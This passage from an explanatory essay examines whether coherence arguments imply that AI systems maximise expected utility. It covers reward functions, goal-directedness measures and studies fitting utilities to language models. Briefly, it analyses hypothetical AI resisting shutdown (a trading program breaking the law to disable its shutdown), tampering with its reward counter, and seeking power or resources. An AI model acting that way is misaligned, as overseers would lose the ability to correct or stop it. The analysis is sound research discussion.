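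It also matters that a paperclip count describes the world, not just whether the robot follows its own policy. A robot that maximised the number of times it twitched in its lifetime would guard its power supply and stock up on spare motors. The robot with the list of random numbers does neither. When it breaks down it stops, and its fitted function still gives that history a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's planner is sure to take resources from a region it doesn't care about only when they let it achieve a better result elsewhere, and the robot with the list already has the best possible result.

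### Goals and beliefs together

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study the same problem for an observer who knows how a system would respond to any inputs, but knows nothing about its goals or beliefs. They were inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says we take the "intentional stance" when we explain a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires.

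In this framework, the observer attributes to the system an imagined environment with a success signal that the system may be unable to see. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more likely to occur at least once. Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because the observer can imagine an environment where success is impossible and all behaviour is equally good.

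They then find that the systems that are the *only* best policy for some environment are exactly the deterministic ones. For the twitching robot, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from its pattern makes success impossible. This is Shah's function recast as a belief about the world. A robot that really tosses coins can't be the only best policy, because it mixes several deterministic policies, each of which would do just as well.

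The VNM theorem also fits a utility function to an agent, but only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary. McGregor and colleagues find that many environments, sometimes very different ones, can single out the same policy. The VNM theorem starts from preferences between lotteries with given probabilities, whereas behaviour alone supplies neither the preferences nor the probabilities. A robot that always presses the red button may want paperclips and believe the button makes paperclips, or want staples and believe it makes staples.

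An agent's goals can even distort the beliefs an observer attributes to it. Suppose a robot's goal is to succeed at least once. It has a 0.9 chance of succeeding on its first step and entering room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A leaves its chance of at least one success at 0.9, while B raises it to 1, so it chooses B. It acts as if it were sure of being in room Y, although it is probably in X.

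McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to judge which permissible attributions are better than others. They suspect the answer lies in the limits on a system's memory and other resources.

### Simplicity as a test

In a reply to Shah, Fernandez proposes a test of this kind, which counts a system's behaviour as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat the system as an expected-utility maximiser. The best way could be the quickest, or the one that can be written as the shortest computer program. For example, it is quicker to predict a chess program's next move by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

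The twitching robot fails the test of length because describing it as a utility maximiser takes a longer program than listing its twitches. If the list contains 1,000 random left or right twitches, a program that prints them needs about 1,000 bits for the list. A program that models the world and searches for the action with the highest fitted utility needs the same list inside its utility function, plus the code for modelling and searching, and its predictions are no better. For a machine that has made 1,000 choices between paperclip lotteries, a short instruction to choose the lottery with the highest average number of paperclips can replace the list.

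A utility function describes an agent's choices compactly when the same outcomes keep coming up. Shah notes that listing an agent's choice between every pair of *n* outcomes takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries, whereas a utility function takes only *n*. For 1,000 outcomes, that is 499,500 entries against 1,000. But no complete history happens twice, so a utility function fitted to histories needs a separate entry for each piece of behaviour it is supposed to explain.

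The test makes predictions possible again, because a short rule that fits a machine's past choices also implies what it will do next, assuming the machine keeps following the rule. The result also depends on who is predicting, if the test measures ease of prediction, or on the programming language, if it measures description length, though switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount. Shah objects that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, and that this is no reason to fear a laptop takeover. The objection is stronger against the version based on ease of prediction than against the one based on length, since a laptop's shortest description is presumably mechanical.

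Fernandez also expects most systems cleverer than us to pass the test, but that is a separate claim about which machines people will build. The commenter who corrected Shah's formula offers some support for it by pointing out that most policies have no pattern and would be impossible to store. With one yes-or-no observation per step, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible histories after 300 steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Shah replies that a robot with random numbers wired to its motors is easy to build.

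### Values over the state of the world

Another fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world. The forum post *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this in a setting where every action has one definite result and only the state at some final time has value.

Suppose a robot could be in any of twenty rooms, each with the same two exits. One exit leads to a final state with ten paperclips, the other to a state with nine. If only the final state matters, a robot that would take the first exit from one room and the second from another must be indifferent between the two states. If a coin toss determined the robot's exit for each room, the chance of it using the same exit in all twenty would be 1 in 524,288, so its behaviour would almost certainly rule out a preference for either state. It could still be indifferent, and *A simple toy coherence theorem* points out the extreme case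 in which every final state has the same value.

To run this test, we need to know what the robot would do in rooms it never enters. One commenter makes this point against Shah, who agrees that the claim that an agent maximises expected utility has content once we know this counterfactual behaviour. But the information helps only if we assume that the same outcome can occur in two different situations. If ten paperclips reached from room 3 count as a different outcome from ten paperclips reached from room 7, we can fit a utility function to any pattern of exits.

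That assumption matters because values over momentary states can't express a concern for how things came about, such as whether the machine kept a promise. Shah also asks why an AI system should care only about states of the world. There may be good reasons to expect this, for instance that people will want machines that achieve results. Another commenter concludes that the case for danger needs an argument that the machine will care about outcomes, which the axioms don't supply, and an argument that a capable machine that cares about outcomes will seek power.

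The choice between states and actions also affects the second part. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, after which the world ends up dark whatever commands it issues, or stay on and choose between final states X and Y. Four of the six strict rankings of these three final states put X or Y on top, so the robot would stay on under most rankings. This tendency towards survival disappears if the robot instead ranks sequences of its own commands. Suppose it can switch off or stay on, and then issue either of two further commands, which have no effect if it is off. That makes four sequences, and the robot would stay on under exactly half of their possible rankings.

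Counting rankings is only a rough guide, because designers don't pick goals at random. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalises power-seeking and concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has some truth. He doubts that the claim helps us predict much, since we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

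### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with twitching, but thinks it is more useful to ask how coherence changes the probabilities. She also argues that behaviour an observer can interpret as coherent may still be incoherent given what is going on inside the machine.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount in return for evening-only access. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence. But if the program's internal workings favour better gym access and more money, and weigh them inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to change.

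Grace expects such a change to make the machine's preferences more consistent but otherwise leave it much as it was. A machine that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue ones and at fifteen will probably settle on a figure like twelve. It is much less likely to start preferring one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It also pursues its goals harder, because it now wastes less.

Grace's summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists the conditions for a machine to reform itself in this way. The machine must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to justify the effort, and the machine must treat them as a reason to change. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to reform is, and she observes that people still violate independence in the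 pattern Allais found.

This argument predicts how a machine will change if it already has something like preferences about ordinary things such as money or clicks. It predicts less about a machine that starts out caring about its own conduct. If reform leaves a machine much as it was, a rule-follower should become a more consistent rule-follower. Another commenter thinks that probabilities aren't the main thing missing, and that the debate needs a better account of goal-directedness.

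Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with Shah's core argument but reads the older claim in the other direction, to mean that if an agent has goals, expected-utility maximisation is the right model of it. Kosoy concedes that this claim has almost no content without further constraints, and identifies goal-directedness with the ability to make sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world. A machine that builds a good enough model of the world will discover that resources and survival are useful for almost any plan.

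Shah answers that a planner need not pursue anything, and cites Google Maps, which finds routes without gathering resources. Kosoy replies that Google Maps works only within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent machine would build its own. Even so, a machine that knows resources are useful will seek them only if it chooses its plans for their effects on the world.

### Utilities over a machine's own actions

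A recent forum essay uses Shah's construction to design an agent. It starts with a hypothetical trading program that maximises only profit and would break the law to do so. A second program has a utility of 1 whenever it copies the first program's legal trades, or makes no trade where the first would have broken the law, and 0 otherwise. The second program is an expected-utility maximiser and trades just as well within the law, but its utility function doesn't reward it for acquiring more money or computers.

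The program's behaviour depends on how its scores combine over time. Suppose it gets one point for every day of lawful trading, and its owners plan to shut it down tonight. If it could break the law today to disable the shutdown and then trade lawfully for another hundred days, it would score 100 instead of 1. It would therefore resist shutdown, just as the robot in the step-by-step version would skip the twitch that burns out its motor. An all-or-nothing score removes this incentive, but after a single accidental breach every future is worth zero and the program has no reason to obey any rule. Judging each action only by that day's score avoids both problems, but the program then can't plan ahead to stay within the law.

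The essay grants that such machines may be harder to build than machines that pursue results. A trading firm, for example, learns its profit every day but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. The essay's most familiar example of a limited machine is a chess program, which plays far better than any person and considers only legal moves. But a commenter under Shah's essay describes how a chess program might acquire resources by accident. If the program learns how widely to search, it could learn to search very widely early in a game because this improves its later play. The early searches use up the computer's memory, so the operating system shuts down other programs to free some. The chess program would then have more memory, without representing anything beyond the board.

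## Trained systems: reinforcement learners and language models

The designer of an expected-paperclip maximiser writes the paperclip count into the machine's decision rule. Developers instead train most modern AI systems, adjusting each system until it does well on a numerical measure, such as a score for each action. This measure is cardinal, because the training program adds and averages its values. The finished system may or may not contain any such measure.

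### The sum of rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a system repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, and gets a number called a *reward* at each step. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, *r*₂ the reward at the second, and so on, and E is the probability-weighted average. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

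If the reward is the number of paperclips made at each step and γ is 1, the best policy is the one an expected-paperclip maximiser would follow. With γ = 0.9, the best policy takes 10 paperclips now over 15 five steps later, because 15 × 0.9⁵ is about 8.9.

The sum needs a common unit across time steps, just as the planner with separate regions needed one across regions. The choice of zero also matters. Suppose γ is 1 and a machine can make either 40 paperclips in one step or 35 over ten steps, and then stop. It prefers to make 40. Adding 1 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 41 and 45, so the machine then prefers the slower plan.

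### When a sum of rewards can represent a preference

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions.

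If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function over whole histories represents it. One could then define each reward as the change in utility from adding one step to the history. But computing that reward might require remembering the whole history, so Bowling and colleagues ask when the reward can depend on the latest step alone.

The answer is a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, it requires that putting a step *t* in front of two histories A and B always changes the difference between them by the same factor:

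*u*(*t* then A) − *u*(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) × (*u*(A) − *u*(B))

The factor γ(*t*) must lie between 0 and 1. It may depend on the step but not on A or B. A preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward function *r* and discount function γ give

*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

for every step *t* and history *h*, with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The reward function is unique except for its unit.

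Three of the earlier machines show what the fifth axiom adds. All of them satisfy the first four over finite lotteries.

| Utility of N paperclips | Reward for a step that makes *n* | Discount after that step |
|---|---|---|
| N | *n* | 1 |
| 1 − e^(−αN) | 1 − e^(−α*n*) | e^(−α*n*) |
| ln(1+N) | none works | none works |

The exponential machine fits the formula because its discount depends on how many paperclips it has just made. With α = 0.01, a step that makes 40 paperclips earns a reward of 0.33 and multiplies the weight of all later rewards by 0.67.

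The logarithmic machine doesn't fit, because making 10 paperclips first shrinks its differences in utility by different factors. The difference between making 100 more and making none shrinks from 4.62 to 2.31, a factor of 0.50. The difference between making 1,000 more and making none shrinks from 6.91 to 4.52, a factor of 0.65. The designer can solve this by letting the machine observe its running total, since the reward can then be the increase in ln(1+N).

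Bowling and colleagues take another example of the memory problem from earlier work. A machine must press the red button in one room and the blue button in another, but it doesn't matter which room gets which. If a reward that depends only on the room and the button makes both policies optimal, then either button is optimal in either room, so pressing red in both rooms is also optimal, even though it fails the task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind, and gives efficient algorithms that find one when it exists.

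Other goals violate the original axioms. Suppose a machine must maximise its average number of paperclips while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan X makes 50 paperclips with 10 units, and plan Y makes 100 with 12, so only X is allowed. Now suppose either plan has a 50% chance of being cancelled, in which case it makes no paperclips and uses no energy. X then averages 25 paperclips and 5 units, and Y averages 50 paperclips and 6 units. Both plans are now within the limit, so the machine switches to Y. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on averages can violate independence.

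The completeness axiom rules out a machine that values both paperclips and staples but has no exchange rate between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

### Optimal policies without a reward function

A goal that no reward function expresses can still have an optimal policy. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) consider a system with finitely many observations, actions and time steps. They call a policy optimal if, after every history that could occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as the one any other policy would lead to.

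They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the preference is complete, transitive and *consistent*. Consistency is the half of independence that requires that if B is at least as good as A, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

A machine that refuses any avoidable risk of a meltdown meets these conditions. It ranks every lottery with no chance of a meltdown above every lottery with some chance of one. It ranks the safe lotteries by their average number of paperclips and the others only by the chance of a meltdown. It prefers 100 paperclips to 40, but if each comes with a one per cent chance of a meltdown, it is indifferent between them. These preferences violate independence and no reward function expresses them, but the machine can still find an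 optimal policy by working backwards from the last step.

The median maximiser doesn't meet the conditions. Before the inspection that may void its output, it prefers the policy of choosing A (40 paperclips for sure) afterwards, but once the inspection is over, it prefers B (100 with probability 0.6). No policy is best both before and after the inspection, although the machine can rank every pair of lotteries.

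In practice, a reward function can also identify a best policy for a goal it cannot fully express. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe goals with a tie-breaker, such as maximising average paperclips and using average energy saved only to settle ties. No reward function expresses this whole ranking, because the ranking violates continuity. But in any one environment of the kind they study, a reward for paperclips plus a small enough bonus for saved energy picks out a policy that is optimal for the original goal.

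Their theorem matters for training from human comparisons, in which people say which of two answers is better. Theoretical guarantees for such training usually assume that an underlying reward generates the comparisons. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic and hard to verify, and show that the learning problem can have a solution without it. But the preference must still rank lotteries, not only outcomes that are certain.

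### The number in training and the goal of the trained system

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward that follows the system's actions to adjust the system's weights, making well-rewarded actions more likely. Once training ends, the program that computes the reward can be switched off. The finished system is a set of weights that turns observations into actions.

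Suppose developers train a system to choose between A, B and C (10,000 paperclips with probability 0.01), with the paperclip count as its reward. If training works perfectly, the system learns to choose C. It could do so by estimating the average number of paperclips for each option, or by always outputting "C". It might also fail to learn to choose C, because there is a 61 per cent chance that 50 tries of C produce no paperclips. It would then choose B, even though its reward in training was the paperclip count.

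Some reinforcement learners contain a cardinal estimate. They learn to predict the expected future sum of rewards for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. Squaring all the positive predictions in a finished system would leave its choices the same, because they depend only on which prediction is largest. The scale matters while the system is learning, because it averages rewards from different attempts.

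Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't assume a trained system will pursue reward. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) cites the essay and experiments by Langosco and colleagues for the claim that an agent often doesn't adopt its training reward as its utility function. This is especially likely when the agent later works in a different environment. A robot whose training room always has paperclips in a red box might learn to fetch red boxes. It would earn the same reward in training whether it was after paperclips or red boxes, so training doesn't favour either goal.

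By this argument, a trained system need not pursue reward, but some systems might. If a system understands how its developers calculate the reward, it could score well by pursuing that number, even where simpler goals fail. Such a system might tamper with the reward counter, as Omohundro's chess robot might with its register of games won. A robot that wanted red boxes would have no reason to do this. We therefore can't predict from the reward function alone which of these systems training will produce, and Levine thinks a theory that could predict this from the training process would be an important advance.

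### Goals written as probabilities

Levine contrasts two mathematical views of agents. One treats an agent as an expected-utility maximiser, and the other, from theoretical neuroscience, treats it as an *active predictor*. An active predictor's goal is a probability distribution *g* over the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to make what it observes unsurprising under *g*. For example, an agent that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

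The *surprise* of an observation *x* is −log *g*(*x*). Minimising expected surprise is therefore the same as maximising expected utility with

*u* = Σ log *g*(*xₜ*)

where the sum runs over time steps. To turn the paperclip count into a goal of this kind, we give each count N a probability proportional to e^(*c*N), for some positive number *c*. If the only possible counts are 0, 40, 100 and 10,000 and *c* is 0.0001, the probabilities are about 17.4, 17.5, 17.6 and 47.4 per cent. An agent that minimises expected surprise under this distribution always chooses as the expected-paperclip maximiser does. The cardinal scale is in the ratios between the probabilities. If there is no limit on the count, the numbers e^(*c*N) add up to infinity and no such distribution exists.

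An active predictor also values information for its own sake. It minimises its expected surprise minus the amount it expects to learn about the world's hidden state, and Levine notes that the utility view has no such term for learning. The result of a fair coin toss carries ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. With *c* = 0.0001, the agent would give up to 6,931 paperclips to learn the result of a toss unrelated to paperclips, but with *c* = 0.01 it would give up at most 69. The unit of the goal is no longer arbitrary, because the agent weighs paperclips against information.

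Developers also use prediction in the first stage of training a language model, when they minimise its average error in predicting the next word or word-fragment in human writing. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. None of these training objectives is a utility for states of the world, such as a fall in poverty, so it is an open question whether the trained model has one.

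### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a utility function in language models' choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and averaged the results.

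They then fitted a *random-utility model*, in which an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next. In their version, the utility of outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), independently of the other outcomes. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

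The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models, which also had more decisive preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for a model that decided each pair by coin toss.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each of a set of lotteries, as if it were another outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. Some lotteries had stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In others, such as an election, the model had to judge the odds itself. For both kinds, the difference between the two utilities shrank as models became more capable. For lotteries without stated odds, the correlation between this difference and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.68.

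The researchers also tested models on 20 small scenarios. Larger models valued each starting point more closely in line with its likely outcomes. The match was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

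The study's main text refers to 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, but its appendix lists 28 open ones. The proprietary models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. Newer models have since replaced all five.

### Gaps, wording and personas

A forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap. The paperclip-and-staple machine would also have to answer "A" or "B", and might do so decisively. Decisiveness shows only that the model makes the same choice each time, though Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a sign of completeness.

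When a model had no clear preference, it often picked the same letter regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because treating such answers as a fifty-fifty split made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. But a model that couldn't compare the options might do the same. Thornley's test of slightly improving one option could help distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

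To test whether rewording affected GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and phrasing, and put the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated. This is good evidence of stability for these two models, though some close choices could flip even when the correlation across many outcomes is high.

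A change of persona had a much larger effect. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, compared with 0.98 for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The same weights can therefore produce very different utility functions, and a fitted function may describe the character the model is playing.

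### Tests of newer models

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject. The models also passed checks for transitivity. The paper then used the resulting rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap".

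Models' moral choices were less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of short moral cases that varied in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, but the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair of principles in only 8 of those 36. GPT-5.2 did best, with a ranking fitting 10 of its 12 sets and 6 of those meeting the 90% threshold. For the other four models combined, a ranking fitted 26 of 48 sets, and only 2 met the threshold. Part of the contrast with the fitted utilities may arise because averaging over the order of the options hides order effects.

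Transitivity is not the only condition a model must meet before we can read stable preferences into its choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out two more. The model must give an option the same utility whatever label the option appears under. It must also satisfy the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding a further option doesn't change the relative chances of choosing the existing ones. (This is a different condition from the VNM independence axiom.)

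A model's choices can be free of cycles and still not fit a single set of utilities with simple noise. Suppose it picks *x* over *y* 80 per cent of the time, and *y* over *z* 80 per cent of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to pick *x* over *z* at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, it violates this condition without creating a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested. A single ranking with noise that is independent and the same for every outcome could not explain them.

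That finding doesn't quite refute the fit in *Utility Engineering*, because the fit gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 3.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The formula gives 69 per cent for *x* over *y*, 99 per cent for *y* over *z* and only 84 per cent for *x* over *z*. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although each outcome has a single mean utility. The finding still counts against the common assumption that a model's inconsistencies are uniform noise around one ranking.

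Evidence on whether language models satisfy the four VNM axioms is mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study from the same year that found widespread violations, though models complied much better when they wrote out more reasoning before answering. It also cites work that exploited language models with money pumps and with sets of bets that guaranteed them a loss. The paper adds that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible utility function.

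A stable scale is harder to achieve than a stable ranking. If a model values one item at $30 and another at $20, it should value the difference at $10 when asked to compare them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one dollar-valued utility function can reproduce a model's answers to both kinds of question, and concludes that the answers are not self-consistent. But those answers were judgements about what some described person would want, so they are weak evidence about the model's own preferences.

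### What a good fit can show

The random-utility model has only 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, to predict choices between 124,750 pairs. It could easily have failed on choices the researchers held back, so a good fit is informative, unlike the fit of Shah's function to a twitching robot.

But the headline accuracy is evidence for a ranking, not a scale. The researchers calculate it by converting each probability into a prediction that the model will choose *x* or *y*. The formula predicts *x* whenever μ(*x*) is higher than μ(*y*), whatever the variances, so any change to the means that kept their order would leave the predictions and the accuracy unchanged.

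The choice frequencies contain some information about distances, but only because the model's choices are inconsistent. If a model always chose 10,000 paperclips over 100 and 100 over 40, its choices wouldn't show which of the two differences was larger. So as models choose more consistently, frequencies alone provide less information about the scale.

The same caution applies to the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to quantities of a good. GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing closely followed a logarithm, and they used such curves to estimate that it would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A logarithmic curve might reflect diminishing returns, or it might mean that the model always prefers more but distinguishes 1,000 from 1,100 less reliably than 10 from 110. Researchers could test which explanation is right by offering the model a choice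 between a sure 40 units and an even chance of 10 or 100. A model with logarithmic utility would take the sure 40, although the gamble averages 55.

The lottery tests are the most important part of *Utility Engineering* for the question of cardinal utility, because if utilities fitted to outcomes that are certain also predict how a model values gambles, then the sizes of the differences between those utilities are meaningful. The results suggest that these predictions are more accurate for more capable models, but a shrinking average error is weaker evidence than direct tests of independence and continuity.

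Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear formulas, called *probes*, to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose. A model trained on human writing could represent how desirable people find an outcome because doing so helps it predict text. The team suspects that larger models' utilities resemble one another because the models share training data.

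A stronger test would change the internal quantity and check whether the model's choices changed as predicted, as researchers have tried to do by steering a model towards risk aversion. It would also examine the model's actions, not just its answers. When the team retrained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but the share of open questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. The retraining evidently changed the model's stated preferences without bringing its other answers into line with them.

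### Measuring goal-directedness

If a good fit doesn't prove that a system has goals, researchers need another way to measure goal-directedness. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a policy is to arise from two processes. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. By this measure, a policy is more goal-directed the more likely it is under the second process relative to the first.

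This approach handles the twitching robot better than fitting a single function does. Some reward function makes the robot's twitching optimal, but few randomly chosen ones would. A stricter version uses only functions that reward a few situations, because a system then has to plan several steps ahead to reach them.

Since these probabilities are hard to calculate, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which process produced a policy. If the two processes are equally common and the classifier gives the second a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. They tested this in 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose to stay where it was. Goal-directed policies rarely did, and they also tended to keep more states within reach. The score depends only on behaviour, so it can't show whether an agent has an internal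 utility. A table that listed an optimal policy would score as highly as a machine that calculated it.

Xu and Rivera's experiment with language models used LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. They trained some copies on every word fragment of the answers to mathematics problems, and others on only one or ten random fragments per answer, to roughly imitate rare rewards. A classifier given the models' internal activity could usually tell these copies apart, even on a second set of problems. This may show only that different training leaves different traces. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed standard of goal-directedness to check their results against.

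Another approach is to change the environment and see whether the system still succeeds. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, it turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. A system that kept the room warm however it was wired would need some model of what its actions do. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved a theorem along these lines. Under certain technical conditions, if an agent does nearly as well as possible under every change of a certain kind, an observer who knows its utility function can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices.

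The observer does this by finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose a machine can make 40 paperclips for certain or try a new process that works with probability *q*, and the observer varies *q*. An expected-paperclip maximiser that believes the process makes 100 paperclips when it works will switch at *q* = 0.4. If the observer sees the machine switch at 0.8, and knows that it values paperclips linearly, it must believe that the process makes 50. But a machine that maximises the average of ln(1+N), where N is the number of paperclips, and believes the process makes 100, also switches at about 0.8. The observer can therefore infer the machine's beliefs from the switching point only if they already know its utility function, and vice versa.
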